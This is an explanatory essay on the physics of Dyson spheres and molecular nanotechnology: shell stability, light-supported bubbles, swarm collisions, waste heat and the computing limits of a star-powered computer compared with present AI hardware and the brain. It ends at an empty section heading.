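# Dyson spheres and molecular nanotechnology: what physics permits and what it would mean for a future with advanced AI

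## What it means for physics to permit a technology

A Dyson sphere is any collection of artificial material around a star that captures a large share of the star's light. Molecular nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing, would use machines to make large products by guiding chemical reactions to chosen sites with atomic precision. Nobody has built either, but defenders of each argue that it would break no known law of physics.

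People who study the long-run consequences of advanced AI cite both examples because they suggest how far technology could still advance within the limits of physics. In *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how a civilization could spread between galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume that people can eventually automate any task, especially with advances in AI. They conclude that even taking a planet apart is possible.

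### Where the two ideas came from

The idea of enclosing a star comes from fiction. In the novel *Star Maker*, Stapledon (1937) imagined a community of worlds that put "a gauze of light traps" around every solar system, dimming the whole galaxy. The Nation's *Olaf Stapledon’s Cosmology of Peace* reprints the passage. Ćirković, in *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, counts the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane among the other precursors.

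In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, who credited Stapledon, brought the idea to astronomers in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He argued that the growth of an industrial species is ultimately limited by the matter and energy within reach around its star. For a species in a solar system like ours, he took these to be the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun. He argued that these limits were not absurdly remote. Growth of 1 percent a year multiplies an industry by 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10^37 joules, as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, Jupiter's mass would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight. The collected energy would eventually leave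 as heat, so an outside observer would see a dark object glowing in the infrared at wavelengths near 10 microns. Dyson wanted astronomers to look for such objects, but said he was not predicting what humans would do.

Dyson had written of a "spherical shell", and some readers pictured a solid one. He replied that a solid shell would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits (Wright 2020). The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev seems to have been the first to print the name "Dyson sphere", in 1964. Live Science's *'Dyson sphere' legacy* reports that Dyson still regretted his wording in a 2003 interview, singling out the phrase "artificial biosphere".

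Histories of molecular nanotechnology usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he first asked whether anyone could write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. The text would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000, but there was enough room, because the smallest dot in the encyclopaedia's printed pictures would still be 32 metal atoms across. He also suggested that mechanical hands could build hands a quarter of their size, which could build hands a quarter of that size, with a pause at each stage to make the tools more precise. At the end he asked whether people might one day place atoms one by one, and he saw nothing in the principles of physics against it, provided that the arrangement was chemically stable.

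The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different route to the molecular scale. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that chemists who learned to design protein molecules could use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. From 1986, when his popular book *Engines of Creation* appeared, he described such a machine in more detail and called it an "assembler". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares it to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and so controls where and when they react. His technical book *Nanosystems* followed in 1992. According to *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology*, Norio Taniguchi had already introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for the processing of materials by single atoms or molecules. How much any of this owes to Feynman is open to doubt. Toumey (2008), in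 *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether Feynman's talk led scientists to do things they would not have done otherwise, or whether they gave it that role afterwards.

### Three claims in the word "possible"

Feynman told his audience exactly what he meant by "possible in principle". He was describing what people could do under the laws of physics as they stood. Anti-gravity, he said by way of contrast, would be possible "only if the laws are not what we think". That is the weakest useful sense of the word, and arguments about future technology often slide from it to stronger ones. It helps to keep three claims apart:

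- Permission: no known law of physics forbids the thing.
- Design: somebody has described a particular version of the thing, and every part of that version obeys known law.
- Route: a series of steps leads from present tools to the thing, and each step needs only what the earlier steps have supplied.

Physics clearly permits a machine described as vaguely as "one that joins some molecules in a chosen order", because every living cell contains ribosomes, which join amino acids into proteins in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. It rules out "a machine that puts atoms wherever its owner likes", because many arrangements of atoms would fly apart or react. Most disputes concern machines somewhere between those two descriptions, and nobody can settle them without a design to examine. Even if physics permits each part of a design, the whole may fail because the parts jam, overheat or wear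 each other out.

The following table applies the claims to five examples. A nanofactory (fourth row) is a fixed, enclosed system of molecular machines that assembles larger products from simple feedstock.

| Example | Permission | Design | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion machine | No | No | No |
| Faster-than-light travel | No, under accepted physics | No | No |
| Dyson swarm | Yes | Yes for one collector; an outline for the whole | Proposals only |
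| Nanofactory | Yes for some products | On paper, and in dispute | Proposals only |
| Fusion power plant | Yes | Yes | Mostly, with engineering and cost unsettled |

Physics forbids perpetual motion machines. One version creates energy from nothing, which violates the conservation of energy. Another draws heat from its surroundings and turns all of it into work, which conserves energy but violates the second law of thermodynamics. Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that heat carries entropy, which no machine can destroy, while work carries none, so some of the energy must leave as waste heat to remove the entropy. An engine that draws heat at temperature T_h and rejects it at a lower temperature T_c can therefore turn at most the fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of that heat into work. If the surroundings have a single temperature,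 T_c equals T_h and the fraction is zero. This limit applies to every design because the formula does not depend on how the engine works.

Faster-than-light travel is a slightly harder case. In special relativity, the energy needed to accelerate an object with mass grows without limit as the object approaches the speed of light. Feynman applied the same speed limit to information when he argued that fast computers would have to be small. General relativity has solutions in which a region of space moves faster than light, but the best-known ones require negative energy in amounts that no known process supplies. The Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of molecular nanotechnology by an organisation that promotes it, lists warp drives and time travel among the fictions that can never happen. "Never" is a little strong, but faster-than-light travel, like Feynman's anti-gravity,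 would require the laws of physics to differ from what physicists now believe.

Fusion is at the other end of the table. Physics clearly permits it, since it powers the Sun. The reaction that most plant designs use joins two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to make helium and a neutron. Armstrong and Sandberg give its yield as 17.59 million electronvolts, a little under 0.4 percent of the energy equivalent of the fuel's mass. Laboratories have produced the reaction many times, but after some seventy years of work there are still no commercial fusion power plants. It is hard to keep the fuel hot and dense for long enough in a machine that survives the neutrons and pays for itself. So even a technology with a natural example, detailed designs and steady funding can take a long time to develop.

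The Dyson swarm and the nanofactory both lack a demonstrated route, but for different reasons. Humanity already builds solar collectors and puts them in orbit, but lacks the industry to make enough of them for a swarm. Wright estimates the area of solar panels placed in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, enough to block about one part in 10^19 of the Sun's light. A full swarm would need some 10^19 times that area. For a nanofactory, the difficulty begins with building a single assembler. The smallest one that Armstrong and Sandberg discuss is a published design with a mass of about 4 × 10^−18 kilograms, and they concede that no engineering pathway currently leads to it. Some chemists also dispute whether such machines could work at all.

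### Exploratory engineering and Dyson's existence proof

Drexler gave the name "exploratory engineering" to the study of designs that known physics allows but present tools cannot make. He wrote that its subject is "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will do at any given date. His model was Tsiolkovsky, who showed on paper that rockets could leave the Earth, long before anyone could build one. The economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's definition in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing but objects that the method is little help in predicting how soon the technology will come.

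As Drexler defines it, the method aims to establish what physics permits and how it could be designed, so it can analyse technologies long before anyone can build them. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, says that scientists could have analysed molecular nanotechnology, though not built it, with the knowledge of forty years earlier. Another chapter, *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, calls the timetable unpredictable because it depends on what people choose to work on and pay for.

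Armstrong and Sandberg define exploratory engineering as the search for techniques that are compatible with known physics and that human scientists could also plausibly develop. They admit that the first condition is much easier to show than the second, and use Drexler's nanotechnological devices as an illustration. To bridge the gap, they make two assumptions. The first is that people will eventually be able to do under their own control whatever already happens in nature, so they expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence within a few millennia, one way or another. The second is that people will be able to automate any task, including building factories, so size alone is not a barrier. Both assumptions are reasonable given the record of technology so far, but they are uncertain. They don't show how to develop a technology, and nobody could check them against a law of physics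 as one can check a design.

In a 1966 essay on large structures in space, which Wright quotes, Dyson said that he was offering an existence proof, and that "crude and clumsy methods" were enough for the purpose. In mathematics, an existence proof can consist of a single example, which shows that a kind of thing exists. If one wasteful way of taking a planet apart would work, then taking planets apart is possible, and a more elegant way found later would only strengthen the conclusion. Objections that the method is slow, ugly or expensive therefore don't affect the argument, but finding a step that would fail does, at least until someone repairs it.

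Feynman had reasoned the same way about writing on a pinhead. To show that people could read the tiny text, he used only existing techniques (a plastic mould, a thin film of silica and an electron microscope), and he remarked that better ones would surely be found.

Dyson's second rule in the same essay is about motives. He held that however big or crazy a project was, one technological society in a million might feel driven to attempt it, provided it was physically possible. That rate may be high enough for an astronomer searching many stars to find a builder, but the rule is of little help in predicting what humanity will do, because humanity is a single case.

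### The basic quantities

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Humans used 1.8 × 10^13 watts in 2013, according to a reader's note on the online edition of Dyson's paper, and about 2 × 10^13 watts is a fair round figure for the present. The Sun's output is about 20 trillion times either figure.

Kardashev proposed a way of classing civilizations by such figures. A Type I civilization commands energy on the scale of its planet, a Type II civilization the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale, which Wright describes: Type 1 stands at 10^16 watts, and each further whole number means 10^10 times more power. For a power P in watts this gives

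K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10.

Humanity rates about 0.73 on the Kardashev scale, and a complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would rate about 2.06, which most writers round to 2. The scale is logarithmic, so each increase of 0.1 means using ten times as much power.

The natural unit of length for molecular nanotechnology is the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. A silicon atom is about a quarter of a nanometre wide (Dowling, *Quantum Codebreaker*). The strong links between atoms in a molecule or a diamond are covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons. The bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long, takes about 6 × 10^−19 joules to break, and can resist a pull of the order of a billionth of a newton.

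Heat can break chemical bonds. Atoms at any temperature above absolute zero move at random, with a typical energy of kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10^−21 joules, and breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes about 140 kT. The chance that random motion concentrates an energy E in one place falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), which for this bond is around 10^−60. Even though atoms in a solid vibrate about 10^13 times a second, heat alone would take far longer than the age of the universe to break a given bond of this kind. The weaker attractions that help a folded protein keep its shape are only a few kT each, and heat breaks them all the time. A machine a few nanometres across that is held together by carbon–carbon bonds can therefore stay intact at room temperature, though its parts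 will constantly move at random.

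## What a Dyson sphere is, and which forms can hold together

The forms of Dyson sphere differ in what keeps the material from falling into the star. A shell is one solid body that encloses the star, and only its own stiffness resists the star's gravity. A Dyson swarm consists of many separate objects, each in its own orbit. A Dyson bubble consists of sheets so light that the pressure of starlight holds them up, so they don't need to orbit. Dyson rejected the solid shell, and Wright works through the physics behind that verdict. Nothing keeps a solid shell centred on the star, and its own weight would make it collapse.

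### Why a solid shell drifts

A star's gravity does not hold a shell in place around it, because the net force on the shell is zero even when the shell has slipped sideways and one wall is closer to the star than the other. A narrow double cone with its tip at the star cuts a patch out of the near wall in one direction and the far wall in the other. The area of each patch grows as the square of its distance from the star, while the star's pull on each kilogram shrinks as the square of that distance. (A straight line meets a sphere at the same angle at both ends, so the slant of the walls makes no difference.) The star therefore pulls equally hard on both patches, in opposite directions. This holds for every such cone, so the forces on the whole shell cancel.

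Wright gets the same result from Gauss's law, which implies that a uniform hollow sphere produces no gravitational field inside it. So the shell exerts no force on the star, and by Newton's third law the star exerts no net force on the shell.

Light pressure doesn't centre the shell either. Each cone carries the same amount of light however far away the wall is, so the pushes on opposite walls cancel too. More generally, the light from a star that shines equally in all directions has no net momentum, so a closed surface of any shape that catches all of it gains no net momentum. Wright rejects a 2018 claim by Osmanov and Berezhiani that light would push a displaced shell back towards the centre.

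A perfect shell is thus neutrally stable, like a ball on a level table. Any tug from a planet sets the shell drifting until it hits the star. An imperfect shell is less stable, because the star pulls harder on a patch with extra mass, and the pull grows as the patch gets closer.

Engines could correct the drift. Wright estimates how long a shell with Jupiter's mass could last if it used the Sun's whole output to expel its own material as propellant. If a second Jupiter came within one astronomical unit (1 AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), the shell would use itself up in about 200 years. That time grows as the fourth power of the planet's distance. In a system without planets, the engines could hold the shell in place for all or nearly all of the star's life. The estimate is rough because it depends strongly on the geometry.

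In a system with two large bodies, such as a double star, a shell may not need engines to keep it from drifting. James Clerk Maxwell showed in an 1856 essay that Saturn's rings can't be a uniform rigid body, because such a ring would be unstable. McInnes's *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (2025) extends Maxwell's analysis to two bodies orbiting each other, and finds that a rigid ring or shell can be stable under certain conditions if it encloses the smaller one. The body inside still exerts no net pull on the shell, but the one outside does. This answers the objection about drift for some systems, though not for the Sun, and it doesn't address the problem of weight.

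### Why a solid shell collapses

An object in orbit needs no support, because its motion keeps it from falling in. A shell can't orbit as a whole, because even if it spins, its two poles stand still, and the material there has to rest on the material around it.

The load is easy to work out. Take a shell with density ρ, thickness d and radius R around a star of mass M. Each square metre has a weight of GMρd/R², where G is the gravitational constant. Now imagine the shell as two halves pressed together at the rim. The weight pushes each half towards the other with a total force of πR² times that figure, and the rim, which has an area of 2πRd, must carry it. Dividing the force by the area gives the compressive stress:

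stress = GMρ / 2R.

The thickness has cancelled out. A thicker shell has more material to carry the load, but the load grows in the same proportion.

For a shell at 1 AU with the density of diamond, the stress is about 1.6 × 10^12 pascals, or 16 million times the pressure of the Earth's atmosphere. About 2 × 10^19 carbon–carbon bonds cross each square metre of a diamond, and each can resist a few billionths of a newton, so diamond should fail near 10^11 pascals, less than a tenth of the stress at 1 AU. Tiny, nearly flawless crystals have shown about that strength in laboratory tests. Since the stress falls with distance from the Sun, a diamond shell with a radius of about 16 AU, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus, could barely avoid being crushed.

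It would buckle instead. A thin shell under pressure folds long before the material reaches its crushing strength, much as an empty drinks can crumples under a load that the metal itself could bear. The pressure at which a sphere buckles is roughly E(d/R)², where E is the material's elastic modulus, a measure of its stiffness. Setting this equal to the weight per square metre gives the stiffness that a shell needs:

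E ≈ GMρ / d.

This time the radius cancels, so moving the shell outwards does not help. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would need a modulus of about 10^22 pascals. That is a billion times the modulus of carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms and the stiffest material he could find. Stiffness comes from the bonds between atoms, and the carbon–carbon bond is already about as strong as bonds get. Neutron-star matter is far stiffer than anything made of atoms, but so dense that it would fall short by a factor of 10^19.

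According to the formula, a thicker, less dense shell would come closer to holding together. Wright considers one 100 kilometres thick with a tenth of the density of water, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of about 10,000. But that shell would have 1.4 times the mass of the Sun and would buckle under its own gravity. Struts wouldn't help, because they would also have to support their own weight.

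McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, mentions speculation that embedded sensors and smart materials could delay a shell's buckling, though they would have to work across a body so large that light takes almost an hour to go around it. Wright considers supporting a shell with strong magnetic fields, or with electric charges on the star and the shell that repel each other. He concedes that such a shell might not be literally impossible, but sees no advantage in it over a swarm. Known physics rules out a heavy shell held up by its own strength, and nobody has designed one that uses another kind of support.

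### Sheets that float on sunlight

A very thin shell would not have to support its own weight, because the pressure of sunlight would hold it up. The force from sunlight is proportional to the shell's area and the force of gravity is proportional to its mass, so sunlight can counter gravity if the shell has little enough mass per unit area.

Light with energy E carries momentum E/c, where c is the speed of light. At a distance r from a star with power output L, the light has spread over an area of 4πr², so it presses on an absorbing surface with a force of L/(4πr²c) per unit area. If the sheet has mass σ per unit area, gravity pulls on that unit with a force of GMσ/r². The two are equal when

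σ = L / (4πGMc).

The distance cancels out because both forces weaken as the square of the distance, so a sheet that floats at the Earth's distance from the Sun also floats at Neptune's. For the Sun, the formula gives a limit of about 0.8 grams per square metre. A perfect mirror reflects light straight back, which doubles the push and raises the limit to 1.53 grams per square metre, compared with about 80 for office paper.

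Such sheets are well within what physics allows. McInnes cites a finding from Drexler's 1979 master's thesis that an aluminium film only 15 nanometres thick still reflects light. Such a film has a mass of 0.04 grams per square metre, which leaves more than nine-tenths of the allowance for a frame, electronics and other equipment. Bright, massive stars can support even heavier sheets. McInnes calculates that an aluminium mirror about a centimetre thick would float around a star with 50 times the Sun's mass.

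Keeping a floating sheet in place is harder, because gravity and the pressure of sunlight balance at every distance, so nothing returns the sheet to its original position after a nudge. The Sun's brightness also varies by about 0.1 percent over its eleven-year cycle. If sunlight stayed 0.1 percent stronger than needed to balance gravity for a year, a sheet at 1 AU would drift about 3 million kilometres outward.

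Two smaller effects make this neutral balance unstable. Close to a star, some of the light comes from the edges of the star's disc and strikes a small sheet at a slant, which weakens the push. A sheet that drifts inwards therefore loses support and keeps falling, while one that drifts outwards gains support and keeps moving away. Very large sheets are unstable for a similar reason, because light strikes their edges at a slant.

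McInnes's main result is that a dense enough bubble can stabilise itself. In his model, a vast number of small reflectors form a uniform cloud around the star and shade one another. A reflector that drifts outwards enters deeper shade, where the light pushes it less, so gravity pulls it back. One that drifts inwards meets stronger light, which pushes it back out. He shows that any amount of shading is enough, provided the cloud has enough reflectors to count as uniform and each keeps its orientation, for instance by spinning.

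The cloud's own gravity also helps, because a reflector that moves outwards has more of the cloud beneath it. Light scattered by other reflectors has the opposite effect. If it pushes outwards too hard, the outer edge of the cloud becomes unstable, but sheets that absorb light equally well on both faces would avoid this.

The result comes from a simplified model and covers small disturbances. "Stable" here means that a displaced sheet keeps swinging back and forth around its place, because nothing in the model damps the motion. A sheet that receives only 5 percent of the unshaded light must also be 20 times lighter than one in full sun. For a mirror around the Sun, that means less than 0.08 grams per square metre, about twice the mass of the bare aluminium film. A cloud could therefore intercept around 95 percent of the light before the mass limit for its outermost mirrors came close to the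 mass of the film alone.

McInnes also finds a stable arrangement with a single giant reflector. A uniform disc hovering beside a star always falls in or blows away, but a disc with nearly all its mass in a ring around the edge can hold its position if its distance from the star is at least 0.71 times its radius. McInnes estimates that it could intercept up to a third of the star's output, although a disc at that distance fills only about a fifth of the sky as seen from the star.

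### Swarms and the danger of collisions

In a swarm, every object orbits the star in free fall, so none has to support the weight that a rigid shell would. The objects can also be large. According to Wright, Dyson argued in 1966 that physics permits rigid structures in space up to a million kilometres across.

The threat to a swarm is that its objects will collide. To catch light that leaves the star in every direction, objects in ordinary orbits must pass over its poles as well as its equator. Circular orbits of the same size around one star are great circles on the same sphere, and any two great circles cross at two points.

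Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, works out what happens if nobody steers. Suppose that the objects move at random through a thick shell of space, at speeds comparable to the orbital speed. The average wait before a given object hits another is the volume of that space divided by the number of objects, the target area of each and their relative speed. When the layer is about as thick as its distance from the star, this simplifies to

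collision time ≈ orbital period / (2π × covering fraction).

For a complete swarm at 1 AU around a Sun-like star, the result is 0.16 years, or about two months. For a swarm that covers 1 percent of the star, it is about 16 years. For a very sparse swarm of 340 discs, each as wide as the Earth, Lacki gets a million years.

The swarm would be destroyed well before the average object first collided with another intact one. Objects at 1 AU orbit at 30 kilometres a second. Lacki assumes that they are a little tougher than today's satellites, so that two equal objects shatter if they collide at about 0.3 kilometres a second. A kilogram of debris at orbital speed carries several thousand times the energy needed to break up a kilogram of satellite. The first collisions, which happen almost at once in a swarm of billions, produce sprays of fragments too small to destroy an intact object. But these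 fragments gouge craters in intact objects and throw out larger pieces, some of which can destroy one, so the number of dangerous pieces multiplies. In Lacki's simulations, this cascade destroys a complete, randomized swarm at 1 AU in 0.0063 years, a little over two days.

Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned of the same process among satellites around the Earth in 1978. Lacki's figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, since he assumes a uniform swarm in which every impact has the same speed, but even with a large error the time would still be very short. Better materials can't prevent the cascade. Lacki finds that even if materials reached the strength limit set by the energy needed to tear electrons from atoms, objects would break at 11 kilometres a second, well below orbital speed.

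A builder would arrange the orbits rather than leave them random. Lacki's preferred layout is a set of circular belts, one outside another, each tilted slightly more than the last. Neighbouring objects then move almost in parallel and would meet slowly. But each belt fills only a small part of the thin layer of space it occupies, so the objects are crowded together. Once they have a little random motion, the crowding offsets the lower speeds, and the collision time is no longer than with random orbits. The collisions are less severe, however, and can begin as harmless bumps.

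Belts whose orbits never cross would have no collisions, but a planet like Jupiter would gradually disturb that arrangement. Through the Lidov–Kozai effect, a circular orbit tilted by more than about 39 degrees to the planet's own slowly becomes long and narrow as its tilt decreases, then changes back. While the orbit is narrow, the objects on it cut across the other belts at high speed. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026) gives about 150,000 years for a full cycle at 1 AU. Builders could leave out the steeper orbits, but the remaining belts would then reach only 39 degrees either side of the equator and miss more than a third of the light. Smaller disturbances could also cause trouble, since stretching the orbits by about 1 percent at 1 AU is enough to make collisions destructive. Even harmless bumps can spread random motion from belt to belt, though wide gaps between groups of belts would slow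 that spread.

### What upkeep the permitted forms need

Lacki assumes that nobody maintains the swarm, because he wants to know whether astronomers could find swarms that outlasted their builders. His results show that a working swarm needs steering and roughly how soon it would fail without it, but not that such a swarm is impossible.

The steering requires little acceleration. A disturbance comparable to the orbital speed, spread over 150,000 years, amounts to about 0.2 metres a second each year. Sunlight alone could supply that for thin collectors, which could steer by tilting. It pushes on a panel of 100 grams per square metre with nearly 0.8 percent of the force of the Sun's gravity, enough to change the panel's speed by more than 1,000 metres a second over a year. A habitat with a tonne of material behind each square metre would get only about 0.14 metres a second a year from sunlight,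 less than the 0.2 required, so it would need engines.

Reliability is the harder part. If a swarm had a billion objects and each failed once a century, about 27,000 would go out of control every day. Working objects would have to dodge them, or tugs would have to fetch them, before they drifted into a neighbouring belt. Crews could also collect debris after a collision, but they would have only a day or two in a complete swarm with mixed-up orbits. They would have much longer in orderly belts, where the pieces move slowly relative to their neighbours.

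Another remedy is to use orbits that don't cross. McInnes points to "displaced" orbits, in which sunlight holds a reflector above or below the plane of the star's equator as it circles the star. These orbits can be parallel, like lines of latitude on a globe. Lacki calls the idea of floating objects at high latitudes elegant, but warns that losing reflectivity or control over their angle might upset the balance. The reflectors nearest the poles would hardly orbit, so they would have to be about as light as the sheets of a bubble.

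A sparse bubble needs constant adjustment to stay in place, even without collisions. The Sun is also slowly brightening, and Lacki estimates that this alone would clear unsteered floating sheets from the solar system within about 100,000 years. In McInnes's dense bubble, the brightening would only move the balance point outwards. That bubble comes closest to a physically possible Dyson sphere that needs no tending, though comets would still occasionally fly through it.

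## What a Dyson sphere would supply in energy and computation

A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would collect the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, if its builders could keep the parts in place. It would also have to get rid of energy at the same rate, which sets its temperature. That temperature limits how much work and computing the sunlight can support.

### Waste heat and temperature

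The sphere could not store the energy for long. If it had the mass of Jupiter, it would receive about 0.2 watts per kilogram, enough to fill a lithium-ion battery of the same mass as the sphere in about two months. 800 years of sunlight would be enough to take Jupiter apart, so a sphere that kept its heat would come apart too. Wright suggests only one lasting way to store the energy, which is to turn it into matter, such as antimatter.

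A long-lived sphere must therefore send out as much energy as it takes in, and in empty space it can shed heat only by radiating it. A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^−8. Suppose that all the energy from a star with power output L ends up as heat and leaves through the outer face of a sphere of radius R. Then

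L = 4πR²σT⁴, so T = (L / 4πR²σ)^(1/4).

A sphere at 1 AU receives 1,361 watts per square metre and settles at 394 kelvin, or 121 °C. At Mercury's average distance it would reach about 630 kelvin, hot enough to melt lead. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the Sun, so Dyson's shell, at twice the Earth's distance, would be at about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. He therefore expected it to radiate at wavelengths near 10 microns.

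The Earth receives as much sunlight per square metre as a sphere at 1 AU, but it is much cooler because it intercepts light over a disc's area and radiates from its whole surface, which is four times larger. A panel in a complete sphere can lose heat only from its outer face, since heat radiated inwards lands on another part of the sphere. Panels in a sparse swarm could lose heat from both faces and would run at about 330 kelvin.

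### How much of the sunlight can do work

The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is the Carnot fraction, 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c is the temperature at which the engine rejects waste heat. Sunlight has the temperature of the Sun's surface, 5,772 kelvin, so a sphere that rejects its waste heat at 394 kelvin could turn up to 93 percent of the light's energy into work, and one at Mercury's distance up to 89 percent.

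The Carnot limit describes heat that flows between two bodies. Light carries a third more entropy per joule, so it needs slightly different accounting. In 1980 P. T. Landsberg and G. Tonge worked out the general limit for machines that run on light, now called the Landsberg limit, and Wright applies their method to a Dyson sphere. Light from a star with luminosity L and surface temperature T* brings in entropy at a rate of 4L/(3T*). Waste heat radiated at a power Q and temperature T carries entropy away at a rate of 4Q/(3T). A perfect machine adds no entropy, so the two rates are equal and Q = L × T/T*. The remaining power, L(1 − T/T*), can do work. The factor of 4/3 cancels, so the usable fraction, 1 − T/T*, is the same as the Carnot limit.

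Real equipment would fall short of this limit, partly because an ordinary absorber radiates some energy back towards the star. Wright proposes to address this loss with optical circulators, which send incoming light one way and returning light another. A long series of circulators and engines, each slightly cooler than the last, could in principle approach the limit. He offers the scheme as an existence proof in Dyson's sense. He also works through a more conservative formula, 1 − √(T/T*), for engines that need a finite temperature difference to move heat at a useful speed. It gives an efficiency of 74 percent at 394 kelvin, compared with about 20 percent for solar panels in orbit today.

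Wright also distinguishes three things that a sphere might do with the work:

- Work that leaves the sphere, such as a radio beam, takes energy away with almost no entropy. The sphere has less heat to radiate and runs cooler. At 1 AU it would settle at about 160 kelvin and could send out 97 percent of the energy as work.
- Dissipative activity, such as a biosphere, uses energy inside the sphere until all of it has become heat. Plants store sunlight, animals eat the plants, and their bodies give off the warmth. The sphere stays at 394 kelvin, though up to 93 percent of the energy does something useful first.
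- Computation is also dissipative, but what counts is the number of operations, and the minimum energy for each one depends on the temperature.

In all three cases, a bigger sphere would be colder and more efficient, but further gains would soon require far more material. For dissipative activity, raising efficiency from 93 to 99 percent would take more than 2,000 times as much material. If the first sphere had the mass of Jupiter, the second would have more than twice the mass of the Sun.

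### A computer powered by the Sun

Erasing a bit of memory turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The memory loses entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and its surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, erasing a bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit. At 394 kelvin, the limit is 3.8 × 10^−21 joules per bit. A sphere at 1 AU that used 93 percent of the Sun's output to erase bits at this limit could erase about 9.5 × 10^46 bits per second.

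Wright did the calculation this way in 2020. In 2023 he multiplied the result by 4/3, because radiated heat carries off a third more entropy per joule than the simple formula assumes. This raised the figure from about 10^47 to 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second, but a computer would get the full increase only if it could release some of its heat at temperatures below that of the radiator's surface.

The next table applies the corrected formula to complete spheres of different sizes.

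| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Largest share available as work | Bit erasures per second | Area compared with 1 AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 1,245 K | 78% | 3.4 × 10^46 | 0.01 |
| 0.39 AU (Mercury) | 630 K | 89% | 7.5 × 10^46 | 0.15 |
| 1 AU | 394 K | 93% | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1 |
| 30 AU (Neptune) | 72 K | 99% | 7.3 × 10^47 | 900 |
| About 9,700 AU | 4 K | Over 99% | About 10^49 | About 90 million |

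The temperature in the last row is close to the lowest a sphere could reach by radiating heat, because light from other stars would warm it to about 4 kelvin. Doubling a large sphere's rate of computation requires 16 times the area.

Today's computers are far below these figures. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. The total had tripled in a year, and the article expected similar growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that such comparisons rest mainly on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies that one H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second. The world's AI chips could therefore do about 4 × 10^22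 a second at the end of 2025, and perhaps 10^23 by now.

One 8-bit operation takes hundreds of elementary steps in a digital circuit. If we allow a thousand bit erasures for each operation, the sphere at 1 AU could do about 10^44 operations a second, over 10^21 times as many as the world's AI chips. Most of that factor comes from the extra energy. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, chips equal to 15 million H100s need more than 10 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^16 times as much power, enough for about 10^39 operations a second at today's efficiency. The remaining factor of about 100,000 assumes computers working at the Landauer limit, which nobody knows how to build on a large scale.

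A comparison with the human brain is much less certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. In one, he estimated the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. In another, he used the brain's energy use and the Landauer limit to set an upper limit on its computing. He concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative because neuroscientists have no consensus, and he did not account for memory or for moving data.

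If each floating-point operation requires 10,000 bit erasures, his central figure implies that the sphere could match about 10^28 brains. His plausible range gives 10^26 to 10^30, and if matching a brain took 10^21 operations per second, the number would fall to 10^22. Energy use gives a rough check that doesn't depend on counting operations. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output could power about 2 × 10^25 machines as efficient as brains. Even that is more than a quadrillion times the number of people alive, though whether such machines would matter morally is a separate question.

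The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer could in principle avoid most of this energy use. Each of its steps can run backwards, so it doesn't have to discard intermediate results. Wright accepts that such a machine might do many more operations with the same energy. But noise would still cause errors, and the computer would have to erase the records of the errors it corrected. The limit of 10^47 a second would then apply to corrections rather than operations. If a computer needed one correction for every million steps, the ceiling would rise to 10^53 steps a second. Known reversible designs waste less energy the more slowly they run, so saving energy this way would require more hardware to reach a given total speed.

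### Nested shells and small, hot spheres

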